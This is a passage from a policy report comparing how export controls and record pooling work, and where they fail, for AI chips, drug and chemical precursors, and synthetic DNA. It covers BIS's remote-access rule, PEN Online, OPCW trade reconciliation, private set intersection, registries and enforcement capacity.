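### Whether the duty has existed since 2023

BIS also claims that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. The headquarters test, introduced in November 2023, applies to chips "destined for" a restricted company, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. BIS now says this includes chips for a data centre where a restricted company has remote use of more than half of the total computing power. It invites companies to report their own violations.

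Few people seem to have read the 2023 rule that way when it came out. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the worldwide requirement as a way to stop companies obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. BIS's statement of May 2025 is also somewhat at odds with the claim. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), it called training AI models for Chinese companies at rented data centres a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. If many of those rentals already needed a licence whatever the model was for, BIS would have had good reason to mention it. But the statement concerned a different control, so it does not prove that BIS has changed its mind.

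In BIS's favour, a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant is in an obvious sense "for" that tenant. The word fits much less well when the tenant uses 51% of a shared site. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access. A company that reports itself may get a lighter penalty, but it would concede a point that it might have won.

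The two tests cover different data centres, as these invented examples with one restricted customer show:

| H100s at the site | H100s the customer uses | Share of site | TPP | Older test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Licence | No licence |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No licence | Licence |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | No licence | No licence |

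Shortly before the rule came out, NVIDIA told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A 51% share would roughly satisfy the older test, but not the new one at any site with more than about 1,550 H100s, because 49% of those chips would together exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

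### The burden on operators and the rentals below the threshold

A foreign operator now has to check its customers on behalf of a government that may have no other authority over it. Katten recommends that operators screen customers and their beneficial owners, ask what the chips are for, forbid resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit and suspend accounts. It also advises lenders to check a data centre's compliance before financing it. A large cloud company probably does much of this already, but a new operator with a few hundred customers may have to buy ownership data and hire staff. It could decide to refuse anyone with a Chinese shareholder, much as banks have dropped money-transfer companies.

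The case for accepting that burden is that controls on chip sales achieve little if a Chinese developer can rent the same chips in a nearby country. The rule also lets operators keep serving restricted customers below the threshold and apply for a licence to go above it. BIS will review applications case by case, which Legal 500 takes to mean that it is open to granting them. BIS has not published the factors it will consider, so operators can't yet judge their chances.

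The law firms complain that the threshold is too low, but it could also be too high to stop serious work. It limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long the customer can use them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. A customer with 757 H100s, one below the threshold, could do that much computing in about five months. Leading models now need far more computing, though, and DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments.

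A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, for a total of 3,500. If it were each operator's only restricted customer, all five could truthfully tell their suppliers that they were under the threshold. Splitting the chips would slow down a single large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but it would matter much less for running a finished model or for hundreds of separate experiments. If the customer joined the five sites into one system, they might count as linked data centres, but each operator would have to find out about the other four.

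## Pooling order and trade records across suppliers

Buyers can split orders for chemicals or DNA among several suppliers, just as a company can split its chip rentals among several data centres. Suppose sellers must investigate any customer who buys at least 100 units of a product in a month. A customer who orders 25 units from each of five sellers gets 125 units without being investigated, because each seller sees only its own 25.

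Regulators could catch buyers who split orders among sellers by lowering the threshold at which each seller must investigate. To stop a buyer from reaching a total of *T* unnoticed, each of *n* sellers would have to investigate at *T*/*n*. If *T* is 100 units, the threshold is 20 units with five sellers and 2 units with fifty, and at 2 units sellers would be investigating most of their honest customers. Otherwise, someone has to add up each buyer's orders across sellers, which means collecting records from competing firms.

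Pharmacies in many US states already pool sales records for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, the key ingredient used to make methamphetamine. Federal law limits each buyer to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine in 30 days. Pharmacists enter the buyer's details in a shared electronic log, which blocks the sale if purchases elsewhere have used up the allowance. The Government Accountability Office found that these logs helped enforce the limit. However, because they add up purchases by name, they cannot connect the members of a buying group who each stay within the limit.

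### Notices before drug precursors cross a border

Governments pool records of drug-precursor exports through PEN Online, a system that the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) launched in 2006 and that sellers cannot access. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting government sends the importing government a notice with details of the companies and the goods. The importing government can then check the buyer's permit and object in time to stop the shipment. Because it receives notices from many exporting countries, it can also add up one company's orders from sellers in several countries.

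Exporting governments are required to notify only those governments that have formally asked for notices. By November 2024, 122 had asked, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). In the year to that date, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices. The notification system monitored over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025, UN News (2026) reports. In March 2025, for example, authorities used it to stop three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control only three months earlier, according to the United Nations in Ukraine.

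Importing governments objected to 8% of the notices in the 2024 report, or roughly 2,750. Most objections were administrative, and most of the shipments later went ahead, so this figure greatly overstates the number of diversions prevented. According to INCB slides, governments have viewed 85% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, leaving about 75,000 unread.

INCB also asks each country to estimate how much of certain methamphetamine and ecstasy precursors it legitimately needs to import in a year. The estimate works like the 100-unit threshold, but for a whole country. Exporting governments can compare a proposed shipment with the estimate, and INCB asks for an explanation when planned shipments approach or exceed it. But more than 45 countries and territories have estimates over ten years old.

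A recent estimate can also be wrong. Romania's estimate for raw ephedrine rose from 1 tonne in 2021 to over 8 tonnes in 2022. In 2023 authorities in four countries broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine and used a Romanian company to supply the ingredients. Romania then cut its estimate to zero. INCB thinks the company's own requirements may have caused the increase, which would mean that the group's activity raised the limit intended to help detect it.

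In January 2024, France gave notice through PEN Online of a shipment to Libya of 500 kg each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The exporter and importer both appeared to be new to the trade, and Libya had no legitimate need for either chemical in raw form. The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected before France's deadline, but French officials had already released the goods after receiving an email, supposedly from Libya's health ministry, that confirmed the order. The shipment never reached Libya, and INCB believes that somebody diverted it inside the European Union. PEN Online would not have tracked it there, because sales between EU members do not count as international trade.

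INCB runs a second platform, PICS, on which police and regulators share reports of seizures and suspicious shipments. Like Conflict Armament Research's iTrace database, it helps investigators notice when the same company turns up in separate cases. By November 2024, PICS had over 700 active users in 130 countries and territories. In the preceding year they reported about 500 incidents involving 147 substances, only 18 of which were under international control. PEN Online therefore missed most of the chemicals that traffickers were using. INCB has offered a voluntary version of PEN Online for uncontrolled chemicals since October 2022, but two years later only 15 exporting governments had used it, sending almost 1,700 notices in total.

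### The OPCW's yearly comparison

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report their trade in scheduled chemicals after it takes place and without naming companies. In the system that the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office described, each government declares how much of each chemical it sent to and received from every other country during the calendar year. The OPCW then compares the exporting and importing countries' figures. If one country declares exports of 125 units and the other declares imports of 100, the two governments have to explain the difference of 25.

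A mismatch between import and export figures may well have an innocent explanation. If a drum leaves port in December and arrives in January, the two countries can record it in different years. Exemptions can also cause mismatches. Australia required import permits for mixtures containing at least 10% of certain scheduled chemicals, but export permission only above 30%. If two countries used these rules, a 20% mixture could appear in the importer's figures but not in the exporter's.

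To settle a mismatch, a government has to check its own companies' reports, which list individual shipments. This is slow. Australian importers had until 28 February to report most of the previous year's deliveries, so a drum that arrived in early January might not appear in the figures for nearly 14 months.

The comparison also cannot detect a split order. If five exporters in one country each sell 25 units to the same foreign factory, both governments declare 125 and the figures match. The comparison is better at finding a shipment that left one country and never arrived in the other, as happened with the French ephedrine.

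### What banks tell one another

A money launderer can spread payments across five banks so that no single account looks unusual. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets US banks that register with FinCEN voluntarily share information about people they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from being sued for doing so. A bank normally has to suspect someone before it asks other banks for information, so the arrangement helps little when the activity at each bank looks ordinary.

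Singapore's central bank and six large banks launched COSMIC, a platform for sharing customer information, in April 2024. It covers the misuse of companies and trade finance, and payments for weapons proliferation, which makes it unusually relevant to dual-use goods. A bank can ask another about a customer, volunteer information, or post an alert if the customer shows enough warning signs. Each bank must still make its own assessment before closing an account.

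In 2020, five Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to search their combined business payments for patterns that no single bank could see. They replaced customers' identities with codes. The banks began winding it down in 2024, after the EU agreed a regulation that limits this kind of sharing mainly to higher-risk customers. The restriction protects ordinary customers from having their payments searched, but it also defeats much of the purpose of pooling the payments, which was to find out which customers were high-risk.

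### Proposals for DNA suppliers

DNA suppliers share much less. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have a way to exchange information but very rarely use it, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report on workshops that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium ran with NIST. Some participants worried that a buyer could split a sequence of concern among several suppliers. This problem was a low priority at the workshops because pooling every company's orders would be difficult and customers expect confidentiality.

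Participants also discussed a repository for concerning orders only. Suppliers would send these to an organisation that does not compete with them, which would look for split orders and warn other suppliers about suspicious customers. Suggested hosts included a national laboratory, IBBIS, and MITRE, a US non-profit that provides a similar service for aviation safety. Participants doubted that suppliers would send the repository anything that might compromise their customers' secrets.

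Participants also disagreed about what to report. Some customers stop replying when a supplier asks about a flagged sequence. Some participants saw this as a red flag, since the customer might be looking for a less careful supplier. Others pointed out that the customer might have missed the email, or might not care about one sequence in a large batch. If suppliers shared such cases, a missed email could make a customer look suspicious to the whole industry.

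The US policy of November 2026 gives federal authorities part of this information, because screening services will report flagged orders to them. If its contracts allowed it, a service that works for several suppliers could also compare their orders without any supplier showing its customer list to a rival.

### Matching encrypted lists

Two sellers can find out whether they share a customer without exchanging their lists. They could simply replace each customer's tax number with a coded version made by a public formula and compare the codes. But either seller could run every company in the national register through the same formula and decode the other's list. A method called private set intersection prevents this by adding a secret number on each side:

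1. Both sellers use a public formula to turn each customer's tax number into another number.
2. Each seller raises its numbers to a secret power, divides by an agreed prime number, and sends only the remainders.
3. Each seller applies its own secret power to the remainders it receives, and they compare the results.

The two secret powers can be applied in either order, so a shared customer produces the same result on both sides. Suppose the prime is 23, the customer's number is 4, and the sellers' secret powers are 3 and 5. The first seller calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 18. The second raises 18 to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 3. If the second seller goes first, 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves 12, and 12³ = 1,728 also leaves 3. A customer whose number was 9 would end up as 6. Real systems use far larger numbers, so nobody can feasibly work backwards to the customer.

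Sellers can also add up the quantities they supplied without revealing each one. A seller that supplied 25 units splits that number at random, sending 61 to one computer and −36 to another. Neither computer can work out the 25 on its own. Each adds up what it receives from all five sellers, and the two subtotals add up to 125. The individual quantities stay secret only if the people who run the two computers do not share the numbers they receive.

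Some information still leaks:

- A match reveals that a rival supplies the same customer, which is commercially useful.
- A seller can add companies it doesn't supply to its own list to find out whether they buy from a rival. An auditor would have to check the lists against real invoices.
- If only two sellers supply a customer, each can subtract its own sales from the published total to get the other's.
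- Publishing only whether the total exceeds 100 is safer. But a seller that can rerun the calculation with false figures for its own sales could narrow 100 possible totals for the others down to one in seven tries, by halving the range each time.

The method also finds only exact matches. If a buyer uses five front companies, the system counts five customers with 25 units each, unless the sellers have traced all five to the same owner. DNA orders are harder to match because the pieces of a split sequence differ. Suppliers could instead match orders by customer and by the name of the dangerous sequence each piece came from, but every supplier would first have to identify that sequence from its own piece.

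### Legal limits

Competition law is one obstacle to pooling records. A cartel could use a record of who buys what from whom to divide up a market, and an agreement among sellers to refuse the same customer can look like an illegal boycott. Sellers can reduce the risk by giving their records to an independent body that returns only warnings, and by deciding separately how to respond to each warning.

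The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, protects people and not companies, but order records name owners, staff and sole traders. Anyone who pools these records therefore needs a legal basis and a defined purpose, and must collect only the data that purpose requires. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions about people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same restriction could apply to a registry if its warnings led suppliers to refuse people automatically.

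Orders can also contain trade secrets. A gene order may show a competitor which drug a company is developing, and suppliers often promise to keep designs confidential. A 2016 US law protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't protect them if they disclose it to another supplier.

A supplier that wrongly accuses a customer could be sued for defamation or lost business. US banks have statutory protection when they report to the government and when they share information with one another under section 314(b). Chemical and DNA suppliers have no equally broad protection when they warn one another, so it is often safest for them to refuse the order without telling anyone.

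Shared warnings can harm innocent people. The credit agency TransUnion compared customers' first and last names with the Treasury's sanctions list and marked any match on their credit reports, without checking dates of birth. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such a warning. He led a class action on behalf of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false warnings.

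Under US credit-reporting law, consumers can see their files and dispute errors, and the credit-reporting agency usually has 30 days to investigate. A laboratory or factory would need a similar right against a supplier registry. But telling a customer about a warning could alert a smuggler to an investigation, which is why banks must keep their suspicious-activity reports secret. An independent reviewer could examine the file on the customer's behalf, and warnings could expire unless someone renewed them with new evidence. But a customer that never learned why suppliers were refusing it would not know to ask for a review.

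### The argument over a central registry

Supporters of a central registry argue that only a body with everyone's orders can reliably detect a split purchase. Small suppliers would get the same warnings as large ones, and a buyer refused by one firm could not simply move on to the next. Investigators could also send one request instead of hundreds, which is part of the case for a chip registry. Encrypted matching cannot fully replace a registry, because it supports only the searches that sellers agreed to in advance. After an attack, investigators may want to search old orders for a chemical or sequence that nobody had thought to include.

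Opponents reply that a registry would be a valuable target for spies and criminals. A stolen file of DNA orders could show which laboratories work with dangerous pathogens and what companies are developing. Errors would also do more damage than they do now, when a customer wrongly refused by one supplier can buy from another.

Pooling would also flag more honest customers. Suppose 300 of 10,000 customers legitimately need more than 100 units a month, and many buy from several suppliers. The registry would flag all 300 along with the one person splitting orders to avoid attention. It could stop flagging the 300 by recording how much each is permitted to buy, but someone would have to check those amounts, and the Romanian estimate shows what can happen when nobody does.

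Suppliers can get some of the benefit of pooling without a registry of every order. Under the EU's explosives rules, private buyers already need a licence, which carries a record of their purchases that they can show to the next seller. No central body holds the purchase history, and another seller sees it only if the buyer presents the licence. This works for a few licensed buyers of a few chemicals, but it would not work for business customers, who need no such licence.

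## Which methods carry over, given differences in scale and law

The EU's explosives licence works because only a few private buyers need one. Other methods depend on different features of their trades, such as a mark on every item or a small number of makers, and may fail in trades that lack them.

| | Industrial chemicals | Synthetic DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Nearly 5,000 sites liable to OPCW inspection in 2019; over 1,300 distributors in one trade association | Over 700 known worldwide | 33 designers on BIS's first approved list; TSMC makes over 90% of advanced chips |
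| Orders or units | No world total; over 34,000 planned drug-precursor shipments monitored in 2025 | No published total | No yearly total; tens of millions of NVIDIA GPUs in service |
| Typical price | $1–2 a kilogram for a common solvent | $100–$1,000 for a gene | About $35,000 a chip |
| Harmful quantity | One drum for a bomb, hundreds of tonnes for an army; small beside ordinary trade | One order | Hundreds of chips or more |
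| Used up? | Yes | Yes, but the buyer can copy it first | No |
| Individually marked? | Batch number on the packaging | No, but the supplier has the sequence on file | Serial number and secret key |

The solvent and gene prices are rough market rates. The chip price comes from Greg Lui's purchase order. TSMC's 2023 share comes from CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The less of an item it takes to cause harm, the fewer diversions a control can miss. Suppose a check detects 95% of diverted items. If someone diverts 700 chips, it would detect about 665 on average, which is more than enough to start an investigation. But someone who needs a single tube of DNA has a one-in-twenty chance of going undetected. For chemicals, how many misses are tolerable depends on the buyer, because an army needs many shipments and a bomb-maker may need one drum.

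### Who can make a foreign trader answer

The Chemical Weapons Convention places duties on governments, which pass laws for the companies on their territory. Britain, for example, collects figures from its companies and sends them to the OPCW, and it met every deadline in the period covered by the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. OPCW inspectors can question staff at a declared plant, but a trader that only stores and sells chemicals has nothing to declare. If investigators trace a chemical to such a trader in Dubai, only the Emirati authorities can demand its invoices.

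Another member could ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in the country. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Requesting one is a serious accusation, and a government is unlikely to make it just to see one distributor's records.

Investigators have even fewer legal powers in biology. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. No international body can demand records from a DNA supplier or its distributor. The supplier can write a right of audit into the distribution contract, and police in the distributor's country can seek a court order. Otherwise, a foreign investigator has to rely on voluntary cooperation.

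No treaty covers AI chips, but BIS has more leverage over foreign traders than either convention provides. It can subpoena companies in the United States. If a Malaysian reseller doesn't reply, BIS cannot force it to, but can cut it off from US-controlled goods, including many chips made abroad. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* names the Entity List and temporary export bans as two ways to do this under the November 2026 rule. The United States may also tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent end-use checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

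These threats work on companies that want to stay in business, but a shell company set up for a few deals can ignore them. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged the alleged operators of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, with chip smuggling. The company had opened 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Those suspects were within reach of US police, but the people behind a shell company in Hong Kong may not be.

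### Trace requests for AI chips

Conflict Armament Research can trace weapons because soldiers and police let its staff examine what they have captured. A smuggled chip is more likely to be running in a Chinese data centre that no foreign investigator can enter. This lack of access is the main obstacle to tracing chips, since the other conditions for tracing are better than for weapon components.

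Chips are individually marked, few companies make them, and the first firms in the supply chain are often American. Suppose a trace needs answers from a designer, a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and that each answers independently. If all four replied at the 40% rate that Conflict Armament Research recorded, fewer than 3% of traces would be complete (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). If BIS can compel the designer and the server maker to answer, only the other two can refuse, and 16% of traces would be complete (0.4² = 0.16). The trail would still be most likely to end at the reseller.

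Even when investigators cannot recover chips that have left the country, they can trace those that customs officers seize on the way out. Morrison Foerster reports that in the Operation Gatekeeper case, workers at US warehouses replaced the maker's branding with a fictitious brand, and the paperwork described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Relabelling would defeat a trace that started from the packaging, but not one that started from the chip's own key.

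A network scan like the one that found B300s at China Telecom might also help. NVIDIA's monitoring software can report a unique identifier for each GPU, and if NVIDIA can match it to a sale, an investigator could start a trace without touching the chip. The operators of China's data centres would presumably close off that access once they knew about it.

### A serial registry for benchtop synthesizers

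For registration purposes, a DNA synthesizer is much like an AI chip. It has a serial number, lasts for years and comes from one of a few manufacturers. The new US policy already requires new machines to get a screening service's approval for each job. If each request included the machine's identity, the service would know which machines were in use, and a registry would show who was supposed to have them.

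Reagent orders give the manufacturer another source of information, because the machines need a steady supply and many owners buy from it. An order from an address that does not match the registry would be a good reason to ask whether the machine had changed hands.

A chip registry can reveal a smuggling ring even if it misses some diverted chips, but a malicious buyer may need only one untracked synthesizer. The synthesizers most likely to go missing are also the hardest to register. Older models can run without approval, and the records may stop when an owner resells one, as often happens with tablet presses. A registry that began with new machines would take years to cover most of those in use.

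Location also matters less for synthesizers than for chips. A chip in the wrong country is evidence of diversion, but a synthesizer in a legitimate laboratory can still make a dangerous sequence. The registry would therefore supplement the check on each job. It would be most useful after an incident, when investigators wanted a list of the machines that could have made a particular piece of DNA.

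### End-user certificates for DNA

The government that signs an end-user certificate for a Schedule 3 chemical has authority over the factory that will use it. It can also check, at least roughly, whether the factory's operator has kept its promise not to pass the chemical on, because moving 50 tonnes of solvent takes several lorries and leaves the factory's stock short.

Neither condition holds well for DNA. Many importing countries have no office responsible for synthetic DNA, so nobody there could check the buyer before signing. The promise is also nearly impossible to verify, because a laboratory can give away copies and keep the original. Scientists share plasmids so routinely that some would probably break the promise without noticing.

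The number of certificates would be manageable if suppliers asked for them only when a sequence raised concern. In the earlier example of a million orders a year, a 1% flag rate would produce about 10,000 requests, fewer than a third of the notices that governments exchange each year about drug precursors. Delay would be a bigger problem, since a researcher who expects a gene within a couple of weeks might wait months for a ministry to reply.

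A statement signed by the laboratory's biosafety officer would be quicker. It would give the supplier a second person to question and make a lie easier to prosecute, even if nobody could verify the promise about sharing. Forgery would still be a risk, as it was with the Libyan ephedrine order.

### Capacity checks on chemical buyers

Morrison Foerster advises suppliers of AI hardware to confirm that a buyer has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips it orders. This works well because a server's specification lists its power draw and a large electricity supply is hard to fake. To run a similar check, a chemical seller would need something an outsider can observe about a factory that is just as closely tied to what the factory buys.

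A buyer's output is the best candidate for checking its stated use of a chemical. If an ink contains 5% thiodiglycol, a factory that uses 110 tonnes of the solvent a year should produce 2,200 tonnes of ink, and the seller can ask who buys the ink. A front company with a rented office and no ink customers would have trouble answering. Frans van Anraat, a trader with no factory of his own, would also have had trouble if his suppliers had insisted on knowing which factory would use the solvent.

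The estimate is much less exact than the one for servers, because factories change their recipes and may keep them secret, and some chemicals go into dozens of products. If the seller can estimate a factory's needs to within 10%, the uncertainty on 110 tonnes is 11 tonnes, or about 55 drums. The check could therefore expose a buyer supplying a state weapons programme but would miss the diversion of a few drums. In the Tikrit case, the bomb-maker needed one drum of peroxide, and the Karwanchi Group's purchase of 160 drums might have looked entirely reasonable for a food company.

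For that reason, chemical sellers should probably use capacity checks for large orders and new customers, and rely on stock counts and theft reports for the rest. DNA suppliers would gain very little from capacity checks, because almost any molecular biology laboratory has the capacity to use a gene.

### Presumed knowledge when a customer will not answer

Under the November 2026 chip rule, a seller that ignores a data centre's refusal to answer questions about its customers is presumed to know that the chips are for a prohibited use. Chip sellers can afford to comply. Ten hours of a specialist's time at $80 an hour costs $800, which is about 0.01% of Lui's $7.6 million order, but eight times the price of a $100 gene and several times the price of a drum of solvent. Data centres also have a strong reason to answer because they have few other places to buy comparable chips, whereas a chemical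 customer who dislikes the questions can usually find another distributor.

The chemical trade might gain more from the presumption in court, though. The Iranian claimants lost their case against Melchemie in the district court because they could not prove what the company had known about Iraq's plans. If the law had required the company to ask about the end use, and had presumed that it knew the plans when Iraq refused to say, the claimants would have needed only the order and the unanswered letter as evidence. Courts would be right to resist such a presumption in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove what the accused knew. It would fit better in licensing rules and civil claims, and only for large orders, since a small trader may ignore a questionnaire because nobody there deals with them.

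DNA suppliers could easily adopt a milder version, in which they refuse to make a flagged sequence until the customer replies. They usually ask about a flagged sequence before making the gene, so waiting loses them little. This would stop a malicious order without accusing an honest customer of anything. Reporting a customer to the police for not replying is harder to justify, because most flagged orders are innocent.

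### How many inspectors there are

Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. It planned 200 a year in 2024 and 2025, and plans 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, according to the Indian delegation's statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). Even 241 inspections a year would cover only about one site in twenty. The proposed budget had close to zero nominal growth, so inflation will reduce what it can pay for.

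BIS has more money but many more kinds of goods to watch. Its officers made over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), which proposes stationing at least 30 export control officers abroad. The agency processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, or about 32 for every check, though this ratio is rough because officers also check goods that needed no licence. Kamlager-Dove counts 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. If 11 officers made all the checks, each averaged one every two working days, which leaves little time to count the servers in a large data centre and test their keys.

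The agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked for these increases:

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler's count of officials abroad is more than twice Kamlager-Dove's, perhaps because it includes other posts or recent recruits. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* puts the enforcement request lower, at about $255 million out of $450 million for the whole agency. He had an obvious interest in describing his staff as overworked, but the independent figures on end-use checks support him.

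BIS tries to make up for the shortage of inspections with large fines. Kessler says its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Fines of that size give a big manufacturer good reason to check its customers, but they do not deter a shell company with no assets. Even a few inspections can produce leads. ALX Solutions, for example, failed an end-use check in Singapore before prosecutors brought charges. But Kamlager-Dove warns in a proposal that failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put innocent companies on its watch lists, which is more likely if officers are rushed.

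No comparable body routinely inspects DNA suppliers. NIST is supposed to test those that want US certification, if it gets funding, and the EU's proposed audits are not yet law. But DNA suppliers are unusually cheap to test because an auditor can place an order. One $1,000 order a year with each of 700 suppliers would cost $700,000 before staff time. The auditor would need legal permission and a harmless sequence that would trigger an alarm. A supplier that recognised the test might also behave better than usual.

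Test orders would work for chemicals too. Reuters reporters placed similar orders for fentanyl ingredients, and *Global Shell Games* tested company-registration firms by email. An auditor could pose as a start-up that wanted AI servers and withdraw before paying. In all of these trades, test orders would show how sellers treat unfamiliar customers, which an inspection of their written procedures cannot.

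### Whether strict sellers only move the trade elsewhere

Critics of all these controls argue that a refused buyer will go to a laxer seller or switch to a substitute. The best measurements of this effect come from the US methamphetamine trade. After two big precursor suppliers were closed in 1995, the drug's price recovered within four months, but hospital admissions, which had halved, took about 18 months to recover. If admissions rose steadily over that time, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of them. Traffickers did adapt, but the interruption still had considerable value.

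Nobody has published similar figures for DNA. A buyer refused by one supplier can try another. The buyer could also assemble short pieces or modify a natural gene, but that would take more skill and time. The delay would probably matter a lot to someone working alone and very little to a state laboratory.

AI developers can switch between buying chips, renting them and using Chinese ones. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, expect tighter controls on one of these to increase demand for the others. If cloud access becomes harder while older chips remain available, companies may buy hardware instead, and some of that demand may go to smugglers. If China can import H200s freely, its companies may rent less. These are a working group's judgements, not measurements, but the incentives are plausible.

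Splitting rentals is another form of displacement. Members of the group thought that if a developer could divide a job among about ten clusters, thresholds might have to fall by a factor of ten. That would lower the current limit of 12,000,000 TPP to the equivalent of about 76 H100s, or ten servers. Operators would then have to investigate many start-ups and university groups that present no risk.

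CSIS worries more about honest buyers, arguing that tracking requirements could drive foreign customers to suppliers they regard as neutral, perhaps in Europe or Israel. It points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly over fears of US control through its software. The comparison is weak because several countries can build fighter jets without American permission, whereas most advanced chips come from TSMC, which has to follow US rules. Neutral chip suppliers therefore also depend on US permission for now. Israeli designers cannot qualify for "authorised" status under the November 2026 rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so those without "approved" status face immediate disruption.

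Chinese chips are a more serious alternative, but looser controls may not stop customers from buying them. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers acquire almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Beijing has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also buys a minimum number of domestic chips. Its push for self-sufficiency seems to continue whether Washington allows or blocks chip sales, which weakens the case for allowing them to keep China dependent.

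Displaced buyers may also return to the same seller under another name. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. This was a large failure, but investigators could trace the chips to a named customer once someone opened a Huawei processor. Smuggling that moves to new countries is harder to follow. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), the November 2026 rule does not set out the evidence against each of the five countries it singles out. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether smuggling there has fallen or moved to neighbouring countries.

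Each refusal can also give investigators a lead, but only if the seller reports it. If one refusal in ten is reported, a buyer turned away by seven sellers has a 52% chance of having been reported at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). The EU's explosives rules make reporting compulsory, so the first suspicious order should lead to a report. US export guidance imposes no such duty, so a smuggler can try one American supplier after another without BIS hearing of it.
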